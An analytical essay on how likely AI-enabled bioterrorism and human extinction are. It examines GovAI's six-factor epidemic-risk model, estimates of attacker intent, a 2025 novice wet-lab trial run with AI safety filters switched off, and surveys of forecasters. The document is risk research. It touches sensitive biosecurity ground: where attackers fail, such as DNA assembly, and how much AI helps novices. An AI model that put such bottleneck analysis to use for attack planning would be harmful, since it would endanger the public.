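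This figure is little better than a guess, and they call the method naive themselves. Using the exponent for terrorism in general instead gives about 1 in 400 trillion a year, 500 million times lower. The calculation also treats every attack as if it killed at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents behind the yearly rate killed anyone. And to cause extinction, a disease that had already killed billions would still have to reach the people who were hardest to infect, which small attacks don't have to do.

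### Why it would be so hard

Disease very rarely wipes out a whole species. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found examples mainly among amphibians, and only one among mammals, a rat on Christmas Island. To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach isolated populations, kill people with rare genetic resistance and overcome every treatment and public health measure. Pathogens that kill very quickly also tend to spread less well. Even the worst human losses on record, among some Native American peoples after Europeans arrived, left survivors. The Western Abenaki lost 98% of their population. Losses that severe often meant that several new diseases had struck people with no immunity to any of them.

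Attackers who want human extinction also tend to be alone. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity. But every route to extinction they examined is much harder for one person than for a group, and a group would need several people who shared that aim. People join ordinary terrorist groups because of a relative, a lover or a taste for excitement, and few of them would go along with killing everyone. If Max Abrahms is right that terrorists mostly want companionship, a group that plans to kill everyone, including its own members, would have little appeal to them.

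Several unlikely conditions would have to be met at once, so the combined probability is very small. Suppose that an attack requires a real wish for extinction, years of patience, the necessary skill, loyal helpers and a disease that could reach everyone, and that a violent group has an independent one-in-ten chance of meeting each condition. One group in 100,000 would meet all five. An AI system that supplied the skill and replaced the helpers would raise that to one in 1,000, but the group would still need the other three. The conditions may not be independent, and one in ten is surely too generous for some of them.

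*who shapes global risk* describes a model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson in which a biological attacker must complete a series of steps, from having the idea to spreading the disease worldwide. Attackers with few resources usually fail at one of these steps. Powerful attackers are far rarer but account for most of the risk because they are much more likely to complete them all. The essay concludes that governments and large companies endanger humanity more than terrorists do, even though they don't want to destroy it. Sandberg and Nelson acknowledge that this could change if technology made the steps much easier.

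In a 2023 interview, Stone's *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, Ackerman said that AI could multiply what a small group was able to do, but that extinction by terrorists was not something he would "lose sleep over at the moment". He thought an AI that could destroy humanity by itself might be five or fifty years away, or might never exist. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so his judgement about capability may be out of date, but his reasons for thinking that few groups would want extinction have not changed.

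Some researchers write scenarios to show how the obstacles might be overcome. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five categories of events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans, partly to answer people who ask how this could happen. It presents them as avoidable possibilities, not forecasts. A scenario can rebut the claim that extinction is impossible, but a sceptic who thinks extinction is very improbable can accept that the scenario is possible and keep the same estimate.

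### Whether a tiny probability deserves priority

Some people accept that the risk is tiny but still want governments to prioritize it because so much would be lost. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of 1.4 in a million a year implies about 11,000 expected deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. That is more than ten times the number of people non-state attackers killed with CBRN weapons in total from 1990 to 2020.

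The number becomes much larger if it includes people who have not been born. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did, with a population of 10 billion. Extinction would then destroy 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life, and a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million would mean an expected loss of 22 billion years of life every year. They estimate that spending $250 billion over a century on better health systems might reduce the risk by 1%. At that rate, preventing extinction costs about $18 per year of life saved, compared with at least $25 million for preventing small biological attacks.

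The conclusion depends heavily on how much future people count. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie reduced the value of later benefits by 1% for each year of delay, the cost of saving a year of healthy life rose from $18 to about $110,000, slightly more than rich countries usually consider reasonable. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that ordinary health care would then be a better use of the money, but preventing extinction was still far more cost-effective than preventing small attacks. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to the ethical assumptions behind much of this field, which measures a catastrophe by the enormous future value it would destroy. They argue that most people don't share those assumptions and that it is undemocratic to act on humanity's behalf as if they did.

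Someone who accepts the ethics can still object to the calculation. If the true risk were a million times smaller than Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate, the expected loss would still be about 22,000 years of life annually, or some 450 lives of 50 years each. Supporters can take this to show that the argument holds even if the estimate is hugely wrong. But it also means that no realistic amount of evidence could make the risk small enough to ignore, and that anyone who can imagine a route to extinction can claim public money on the same grounds.

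The same reasoning can support opposite policies. A ban on some kinds of biological research might lower the chance of an extinction-scale attack by one in a billion. It might also, as in Kallenborn and Ackerman's example, leave scientists unable to stop a natural pandemic, and so raise the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life at stake, either effect would amount to millions of years of life, and nobody can measure which is larger.

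Governments could use the argument to excuse almost anything, because with the whole future at stake, even a risk far below the 1% that alarmed Dick Cheney would be enough to justify acting. Kallenborn and Ackerman ask whether a state that believed humanity was in danger would feel justified in mass torture, genocide or nuclear war, and what would stop another state from pretending to believe it.

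Millett and Snyder-Beattie ask for much less than this. They want more research before anyone spends large sums based on such uncertain estimates, and they favour measures such as faster detection of new diseases and treatments that work against many pathogens. Kallenborn and Ackerman similarly want intelligence agencies to keep most of their resources on existing terrorist threats and use a little to watch groups with apocalyptic aims. Faster detection would also save lives in ordinary epidemics, so a government could pay for it without accepting any estimate of the risk of extinction. The expected-value argument is decisive only for measures that would be useless against anything short of extinction, and the case for those measures depends entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to check.

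## GovAI's estimate: from base rates to the risk from an AI system

The risk of a catastrophe smaller than extinction is easier to estimate, because researchers can count or test some of the quantities it depends on. Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, tried to estimate the risk of one kind of attack, in which a lone actor starts an epidemic. He defines a lone actor as one person, or a group of up to five, who is not following the orders of an organisation or a state. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. These definitions exclude Aum Shinrikyo, which was too large a group, and the anthrax letters, because anthrax was not going to spread through the population.

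Righetti wanted to work out how much danger to infer from the tests that AI companies run on their products. Suppose a study finds that an AI system enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus. A government would want to know how many more epidemics to expect, but it couldn't work that out from the study alone. Righetti focused on lone actors partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. His estimate leaves out states and larger groups, so it is closer to a minimum for the biological risk from AI than to a total.

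### Six numbers multiplied together

The calculation starts with the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. Righetti multiplies this by the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and then by the share of those who could also manage everything outside the laboratory, such as getting materials and avoiding the police. The fourth number is intent, the chance that such a person would try in a given year. The fifth is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the sixth is the number of people the epidemic would kill.

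He does this separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. The table gives his central estimates for the world as it is now. The last row is the product of the others.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
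| Share who could make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who could manage the rest | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a successful release in a year | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

The three chances add up to 0.77% a year, or about one release every 130 years. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, which brings the annual risk of an epidemic to 0.15%.

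The figures in the third row differ slightly from those in Righetti's summary table, which gives 67% for the PhDs and 33% for the other groups and labels them as the share who would still be caught or stopped. His detailed tables make clear that these are success rates. If the label were right, more than 200,000 people in the world would be able to carry out the attack, but he puts the number at 89,000.

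Some of these numbers rest on much better evidence than others. Governments publish figures on degrees and wealth, so the number of people is fairly well known. Estimates of an epidemic's death toll can draw on centuries of natural epidemics. Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Even this average depends heavily on a few extreme cases. Most of the estimates he compared fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they drop to between 400,000 and 1.1 million if pandemics that kill more than 100 million people are left out.

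Laboratory success is more contentious. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle with a virus outside their own specialism, and others thought most novices could manage with online courses. His estimate also depends on how long people keep trying. He assumes that of those who put in a month of work, about a third will continue for three months, a sixth for six months and a twelfth for a year. The median expert gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. Most of the graduates who succeed today would therefore be among the few who spend a year on it. An AI system would have to speed up the work a great deal to make a large difference, because most people would give up long before a year was up.

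GovAI's estimate had to rely on records of other crimes for the chance of success outside the laboratory. Of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to get biological agents, 10 succeeded. Only 2 of 32 plots against American presidents injured the target, while 18 of 23 elaborate robberies succeeded. These records suggested a success rate of around 20% for an ordinary novice. The estimate used a higher rate because anyone who had already succeeded at the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable at other things too.

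About three-quarters of the present risk in this calculation comes from the PhDs, who make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people it covers. Righetti assumes they are 20 times as likely as science graduates to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try. The second assumption is based partly on the case of Bruce Ivins and partly on the idea that people who understand a weapon are more likely to think of using it.

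### What the AI scenario changes

Righetti then imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In the first, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus about as complex as influenza within three months. In the second, it helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates at 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in a 2023 study. He estimates that a system that passed both tests, without added safeguards, would raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%.

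The first test measures only one of the changes behind that increase. The table adds his changes one at a time, using the central estimates.

| Change | Annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biology PhDs' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
| Other people's success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Intent doubles among everyone without a PhD | 1.13% |

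(The last figure is slightly above 1.0% because Righetti ran simulations that allowed for uncertainty in every number.)

Only about a third of the increase comes from the result that a laboratory trial would establish. The rest comes from his judgements about what else would be true if a trial had that result. The one that makes the biggest difference is that intent would double, because people who know that AI has made success more likely might be more willing to try. That is reasonable, but no particular evidence supports doubling over an increase of one and a half times or ten times. The annual risk would be 0.68% with no increase in intent, and 4.7% with a tenfold increase among people without PhDs.

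Passing the second test does not change any number. At present, a science graduate who can make a virus is exceptional, so there is a fair chance they could manage the rest of the plan. If AI enabled ordinary graduates to do the laboratory work, they would be worse than the exceptional ones at the rest of the plan. Righetti assumes that the AI system's help with planning would roughly make up for this, and leaves the success rate at 26%.

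In his main result, expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year now to 14,000 with AI. These estimates are very uncertain. His 90% interval for the annual risk is 0.02% to 1.4% now and 0.15% to 13% with AI. For deaths, it is 146 to 35,000 now and 1,200 to 305,000 with AI.

Righetti's headline figure of 2,000 deaths a year is also lower than the expected number of deaths. A 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people comes to 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice as many. His figure is lower because it is the median of his simulations, which gives no extra weight to the few with huge death tolls. A typical skewed curve (a log-normal) with his interval of 146 to 35,000 has an average of about 9,000. A government comparing this risk with road accidents should use an average, so the published figures probably make the danger look several times smaller than Righetti's assumptions imply.

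He also considered an AI system that could help identify more dangerous viruses. He raised the average death toll of an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million, and expected deaths rose to about 52,000 a year. The chance of an epidemic rose only to 1.3%, so nearly all the extra harm comes from deadlier epidemics.

Six specialists, including *Existential Terrorism* co-author Gary Ackerman, and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were an annual risk of 0.1% now and 0.6% with AI, and expected deaths of 2,000 now and 8,000 with AI. These are close to Righetti's estimates, but this is weak confirmation because the reviewers had read his draft before they answered. The reviewers also disagreed a lot with one another, and for some of the numbers, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

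### How many people would try

Righetti thinks intent will be the hardest of the six numbers for future research to estimate. He counts a person as having intent only if they put in at least a month of serious effort. Telling a pollster that a pandemic would be good for the planet doesn't count, and neither does being willing to press Torres's button.

No lone actor is known to have caused an epidemic on purpose, so he looked for other events or beliefs that might be about as common as attempts to cause one.

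| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|
| Past CBRN cases | about 0.01 |
| Plots against US presidents | about 0.1 |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey, for science graduates | 0.01 to 100 |
| Survey, for biology PhDs | 1 to 100 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of five million. The gap comes partly from real uncertainty and partly from arithmetic and definitions.

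The first row is the most direct evidence. A database of CBRN incidents records 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of those people seem to have had scientific or technical training. Rose Hadshar, whose attack rates for different groups appear near the start, also reviewed past cases for Righetti and judged that about two people with science degrees might have chosen to cause an epidemic if modern biology had made one possible. Her one strong case was Aum Shinrikyo, and the weaker ones included al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, which are not lone actors.

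Righetti settles on two attempts in 30 years, assuming that the cases missing from the record roughly balance those that don't really fit. He divides this by 200 million person-years to get a rate of 0.01 per million. But 20 million graduates over 30 years make 600 million person-years, so the rate should be about 0.003 per million.

The presidential figure in the table has a bigger error, which makes it about 40 times too high. There have been about 32 known plots since the Second World War. In the main text, Righetti divides these by 400 million person-years, which gives 0.08 per million, or roughly 0.1. His appendix uses an average adult population of 175 million over 75 years, or about 13 billion person-years. That gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is correct, and in the main text he seems to have used the 400 million person-years per plot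 as the total for all 32 plots.

Even an accurate count of attempts to assassinate a president can't be applied to epidemics without further argument. Attempts to cause an epidemic may be rarer, because far more people with a grievance can imagine shooting a president than making a virus. But assassination attempts may be limited by their narrow motive, the wish to kill one particular person. Righetti considered both points and decided that the two kinds of attempt might be about equally common.

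The estimate from beliefs starts instead with the number of Americans who hold views whose extreme versions might justify an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity or a belief that nature would be better off without it. He put this number at about 450,000, partly by comparing the size of online forums for these views with forums for ordinary environmentalists and conservatives, whose numbers are known from polls. Many members of such forums are surely joking. He then looked at how often people with other extreme views act on them. Among Americans who sympathise with jihadist violence, about one in 6,000 a year joined a foreign terrorist group, while among those who approve of far-right political murder, about one in 650,000 a year killed someone. He combined these figures with a guess at how many violent believers would choose an epidemic, and got a middle estimate of one attempt in the United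 States every ten years, or 0.0005 per million people a year.

This method misses people with no ideology. Ivins, if he was guilty, wanted to rescue his career, and a survey of apocalyptic forums would not have found him. For that reason, Righetti treats the result as a minimum.

He treats the survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) as a maximum, and he suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question. At 100 attempts per million, biology PhDs alone would make 15 serious attempts to cause an epidemic every year.

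The calculation used annual rates of 0.3 attempts per million people for PhDs, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for others, which are hard to reconcile with this evidence. In the appendix, Righetti averages the results of his methods and gets one attempt per billion people a year, or 0.001 per million, with a range up to 0.02. The rate he used for science graduates is 30 times that best guess and above the top of the range.

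A comparison with mass shootings also suggests that Righetti's rate of 0.03 is too high. The United States had 158 public mass shootings between 1976 and 2018, or about 0.015 per million adults a year. Righetti thinks attempts to cause an epidemic are at least ten times rarer than mass shootings, but his rate makes them twice as common. His rate may include attempts that people abandon, while the shooting statistics count only attacks that were carried out. This could explain part of the difference, but it seems unlikely to account for a factor of 20.

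If the same rates hold for people who would fail, they also imply a surprising number of attempts. There would be about one every 20 years by a biology PhD, about three every five years by science graduates, and two a year by everyone else, for a total of nearly 80 in 30 years. Either most attempts leave no public trace or the rates are too high.

### Ten times more intent, or ten times less

Because the six numbers are multiplied, a mistake in intent passes straight through to the result. The table shows what happens to Righetti's headline figures if every rate of intent is ten times higher or lower, and if he had used his appendix's one in a billion for everybody. (The last row keeps his assumption that AI doubles intent among people without PhDs.)

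| Intent | Annual risk now | Annual risk with AI | Deaths a year now | Deaths a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times higher | 1.5% | about 10% | 20,000 | 140,000 |
| As published | 0.15% | 1.0% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Ten times lower | 0.015% | 0.1% | 200 | 1,400 |
| One in a billion for everyone | 0.002% | 0.04% | about 25 | about 600 |

Fifty years without such an epidemic is only weak evidence about which of the present-day risks is right. The chance of going that long without one is 47% at the highest risk, 93% at the published one and over 99% at the two lower ones. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lowest risks as at the highest.

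In the first three rows, AI makes an epidemic about seven times more likely. Someone confident about the other numbers could therefore be confident that AI raises the risk well above today's, while having little idea how many people it would kill. The number of deaths is often what matters for policy. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year. He considers this enough to meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. With a tenth of the intent, there would be 1,200 extra deaths a year, at a cost of about $10 billion. That would still justify safeguards on an AI system if they were cheap, but the case for delaying or withholding the system would be much weaker.

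The last row assumes that PhDs are no more likely than anyone else to want to cause an epidemic. The risk then rises more than 20-fold, because AI helps novices most. So the seven-fold increase also depends on who the would-be attackers are. If nearly all of them are trained biologists, AI that teaches novices will add little risk. If intent is spread evenly through the population, most of the people who want to cause an epidemic cannot do it now, and AI could add much more risk.

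### Why the record may miss people who would try

The strongest reason for estimating intent to be higher than the databases show is that the databases leave out many plots. American police forces have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they prevent, and they may prefer not to publicise them. A person who gives up after six weeks of work in a garage may never be noticed. Righetti's best example is the poison ricin. About eight incidents in the United States have become public this century, or one every three years. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that the true number of attempts was more than ten a year, at least 30 times as many.

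Applying the same correction to the rate of 0.003 per million from past CBRN cases would raise it to about 0.1, three times the rate Righetti used for science graduates. But ricin may be a poor guide to viruses. People who try to make ricin usually have a particular victim in mind, and the project is much smaller, so attempts may be both more common and easier to hide. The specialists may also know of real cases that they can't discuss, or may be used to thinking about ricin. Righetti suggests that intelligence agencies could reduce the uncertainty more than outside researchers can.

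Hidden attempts don't necessarily mean that the danger today is greater. They must all have failed, because people would have noticed the epidemic if one had succeeded. If there have been 80 attempts rather than two, the chance that any one attempt succeeds is probably lower than it looked. Under-reporting is more worrying for the future than for the present, because the number of attempts would matter much more if AI raised the chance of success, as with the two imaginary worlds near the start.

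Intent also changes over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year during the 2010s, and people with no connection to a group carried out half of the later ones. Studies have found that some suicides and public shootings follow media coverage of earlier ones. A long-run average would understate the danger during a surge in intent. If intent were ten times its normal level for three years in every 30, the average would be only 1.9 times normal, about a fifth of the level during the surge.

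But not every prominent event starts a wave. COVID-19 showed the world what an epidemic can do, but Righetti cites a study that found no sign that it had made biological weapons more attractive to the Islamic State or al-Qaeda. This is some evidence against the fear that publicity alone will create attackers, though it is weaker evidence for individuals than for organisations.

The third reason is that intent may depend on ability. Someone who expects a year of work to give a 1% chance of success has little reason to start, but would have more if they expected a 20% chance after three months. If intent does depend on ability, the record omits some people who would attack with AI's help but were put off by the difficulty, and the historical rate would be too low even if every past plot were known. This is why Righetti doubles intent in his AI scenario. The effect could be smaller than he assumes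 if, as Olvera suggested, AI also makes other weapons easier to use. The motives of real attackers such as Ivins and Guy Bartkus suggest that ease is seldom the only consideration.

All three reasons raise the estimate, and it would be easy to apply them until the record no longer mattered. Multiplying by 30 for hidden plots, by five for a wave and by two for easier success raises the rate 300-fold, even if no new attackers have been found.

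### What laboratory trials have found

Researchers can test laboratory success directly, unlike intent. When Righetti published his estimate, he knew of no public study of how well novices do at the kind of work involved. He had helped lead such a study in the summer of 2025, the Active Site trial described earlier, but its results were not yet public. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports them in full.

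For eight weeks, half of the 153 novices could use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. At the start, the models included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in August, Opus 4.1 only days before the end. The filters that normally block dangerous biological questions were switched off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do and which materials to use.

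Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This was a decrease of 1.4 percentage points, whereas Righetti's threshold was an increase of 10. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 points, so the trial is fairly good evidence that these models, used in this way by these people, fell short of the threshold.

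The trial by Hong and colleagues differed somewhat from the one Righetti had specified. His called for people who already had science degrees, and gave them three months and $100,000. Most of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were undergraduates, and about a fifth studied subjects outside science and engineering. More time and training would probably have produced more successes. But Righetti's participants would also have had to buy their own supplies and complete the whole process, whereas Hong and colleagues provided the materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. An AI system that cannot add 10 points in this easier trial seems unlikely to do so in Righetti's.

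AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who came to nearly every session, the gap was slightly larger and was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also split the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more of the AI group than of the others had completed the step. The main obstacle was assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials and novices couldn't spot the errors.

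Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.4. Applying the 1.3 multiplier to everyone without a PhD in Righetti's calculation raises the annual risk of an epidemic from about 0.15% to 0.17%. Even a multiplier of 2.4 would raise it only to 0.20%. On his assumptions, the extra risk from novices using mid-2025 models looks small.

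AI help for trained biologists could raise the risk more than help for novices. If AI gave novices no help but doubled the success rate of PhDs, the annual risk would rise to 0.27%, more than the trial's most favourable result for novices would produce. The trial provides no evidence on this because it included no experts. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, calls for studies of expert teams but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and it is hard to define success at research that nobody has done before.

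Results from computer-based tasks look very different from results in the lab. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices sets of biosecurity-related biology questions. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four sets they beat experts who had only the internet. The AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

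Both results can be true, because an AI model can answer a written question but can help with a dying cell culture only if someone notices the problem and describes it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users, which is evidence against the idea that participants used it too little, though they may not have used it well. The risk depends more on whether novices get better at using AI for laboratory work, or AI systems come to need less from them, than on a few more points on a written test.

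Planning, the subject of Righetti's second test, has been studied for longer. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four early studies. RAND had 45 people write attack plans, and OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biology PhDs. Neither found that AI gave a statistically significant advantage over the internet. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't give enough detail to show whether it was significant, and the fourth study had no comparison group. All of these models are now very old, so the studies are mainly useful as a baseline for measuring change.

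The laboratory result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected forecasts from 77 superforecasters and specialists in biosecurity and virology. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it, an increase of 15 points. Virologists were the least accurate, expecting 30% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. They know the work well and may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

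The same forecasters' answers offer a rough check on how Righetti converts a trial result into a risk. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without. That gap is twice Righetti's 10-point threshold, yet the forecasters' median estimate of the annual risk of a large outbreak only about doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, while his rises seven-fold. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the forecasters' question covered accidents and attacks from any source, many of which AI for novices wouldn't affect. The trial tasks were also easier than his. Still, the forecasters evidently thought that a novice who succeeded at those tasks would face many more obstacles to causing an epidemic.

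They did not expect the threshold to fall soon either. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. These forecasts could be too low, since forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI improves on written tests, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge. Four new leading models came out during the trial, according to METR, and the models available at the end of 2026 are far more capable than any the participants used. The trial cost $1.9 million, and the METR article proposes running one like it every six months, because a result from 2025 cannot show how much a current model would help a novice.

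A repeat of the study would also need to account for motivation. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the study, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. Righetti assumes that two-thirds of real attackers who work for a month would give up before the end of the third month. If he is right, a trial with reliable, well-paid volunteers will overstate how much AI helps the typical attacker, unless access to an AI system also keeps that person from giving up.

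## What forecasters expect from AI-enabled biological attacks

Righetti built his estimate from six parts. Another approach is to ask well-informed people for the total and let them weigh the parts themselves. Williams and colleagues did this in a 2025 survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions. Righetti was one of them, so the survey is not a fully independent check on his figures.

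### A survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters

The median expert gave a 0.3% probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The experts also forecast how that probability would change if tests showed that AI systems had each of 13 capabilities. For several of these, the median rose to about 1.5%. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well people or AI models can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment.

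In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median forecast rose to 1.25%. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% for the scenario in which AI scored highly on a written test. The influenza scenario should be much more dangerous, because a high test score may not help anyone in a laboratory. Perhaps participants took each scenario as a general sign that AI had advanced, and raised their forecasts by a similar amount regardless of the details. If so, we can learn little about this particular test from the fivefold increase.

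The experts were also a small and unusual group. The researchers invited about 1,500 people, told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and got 46 complete responses. Most of the 46 had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But someone who gives up that much time probably takes the danger more seriously than the average virologist does. The superforecasters were invited for their record of predicting geopolitical events, so they had less reason to share this bias. Their answers were similar, which is some reassurance that the bias didn't greatly distort the experts' estimates.

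A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. When Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters almost the same question for their later survey, the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. For an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, a 0.005% chance means 5 expected deaths a year, and a 1% chance means 1,000.

### How the record anchors a forecast

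Forecasters often start from a base rate and adjust it for whatever has changed. Psychologists call this starting number an anchor, and have found that people tend to stay too close to it. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. A base rate is a far better starting point than a number from a wheel, but forecasters can still adjust it too little.

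Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024) reports that superforecasters studying the origin of COVID-19 often began by comparing the history of pandemics that came from animals with the history of laboratory leaks. They adjusted the animal rate for a warming climate and for people moving into places where few had lived before. The leak rate was harder to estimate because the gene-editing tool CRISPR was only 12 years old, and they acknowledged that nobody had a reliable rate for so short a period. AI systems that can advise on laboratory work are much newer than CRISPR.

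Forecasters agree more when they have a long record to draw on. In the institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters gave a median of 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones, while experts on biological risk gave 0.85% and 3%. Both groups could base their forecasts for natural pathogens on centuries of epidemics, but they had little except their own judgement for engineered ones. The two groups in the 2025 survey may have agreed because unfamiliar technology is less likely to affect a forecast for 2028 than one for the rest of the century.

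The forecasters can't have derived their 0.3% from the record alone. After 50 years without an event, Laplace's rule gives 1.9% a year, about six times as high. They must also have believed that such an epidemic is hard to cause. The record is consistent with that belief, but also with a risk of 1.5% a year.

It is also debatable whether such an event has already happened, since Parry and colleagues' question covered accidents as well as attacks. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory should count at least a quarter of an event in the past 50 years, or 0.5% a year, which is more than the median forecast of 0.3% for accidents and attacks together. Forecasters may think a leak less likely than that, or believe that laboratories have become safer. Either way, the 0.3% is a poor guide to the risk of terrorism. If the risk of a deliberate epidemic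 rose fivefold, from 0.01% to 0.05% a year, the total would rise only from 0.3% to 0.34%.

### The test that AI passed years early

The participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Most expected AI to acquire the listed abilities between 2030 and 2040, and the median participant thought it would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, researchers at SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, reported that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team. Williams and colleagues thought AI had probably also passed another of their thresholds, on long written questions about creating biological threats.

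This error affects the 0.3% as well, because a forecast for 2028 includes a guess about how good AI will be by then. A forecaster might put the risk at 1.5% if AI passes the virology test by early 2026 and 0.24% if it doesn't, and give AI a 5% chance of passing. The overall forecast is then 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24%, or about 0.3%. To be consistent, anyone who forecast 0.3% overall and 1.5% after a pass must have given AI at most a 20% chance of passing, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once AI had passed, such a forecaster should have raised the forecast to 1.5%, even though the history of terrorism hadn't changed.

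A forecast can therefore be badly out of date even when its base rate is sound. Adjusting the base rate required forecasters to predict AI progress, which a career in virology does little to prepare them for.

The later survey gives some reason to doubt the conclusion in TIME's headline, that AI could make pandemics five times more likely. Parry and colleagues began that survey no earlier than August 2025, months after o3's result, and used a slightly broader definition that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters' median was 0.3%, but it should have been close to 1.5% if they had agreed with the earlier group about how much a pass would raise the risk.

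The forecasters were mostly different people, and some may have expected safeguards to work. They may also have found the test less impressive once AI had passed it, which would be sensible if a written test is weak evidence of what someone can do in a laboratory. But people anchored on 0.3% and looking for a reason to stay there would behave the same way, and we can't tell from the medians which happened.

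The forecasters made the opposite error about laboratory work, expecting AI to help novices in the Active Site trial much more than it did, as the previous section described. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which half of the participants succeeded, they gave a median forecast of 1.3%.

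Forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to answer virologists' questions, and they overestimated how much the answers would help a beginner. A risk estimate will probably be too high if it corrects only the first mistake and too low if it corrects only the second.

### How much safeguards might help

Williams and colleagues also asked forecasters how two kinds of safeguard would change the risk. Under the first, AI companies would not release their most advanced models for download and would protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Under the second, major economies would require companies that make DNA and similar molecules to order to check their customers and look for suspicious requests. With both in place, the median forecast for the influenza scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes almost nine-tenths of the increase.

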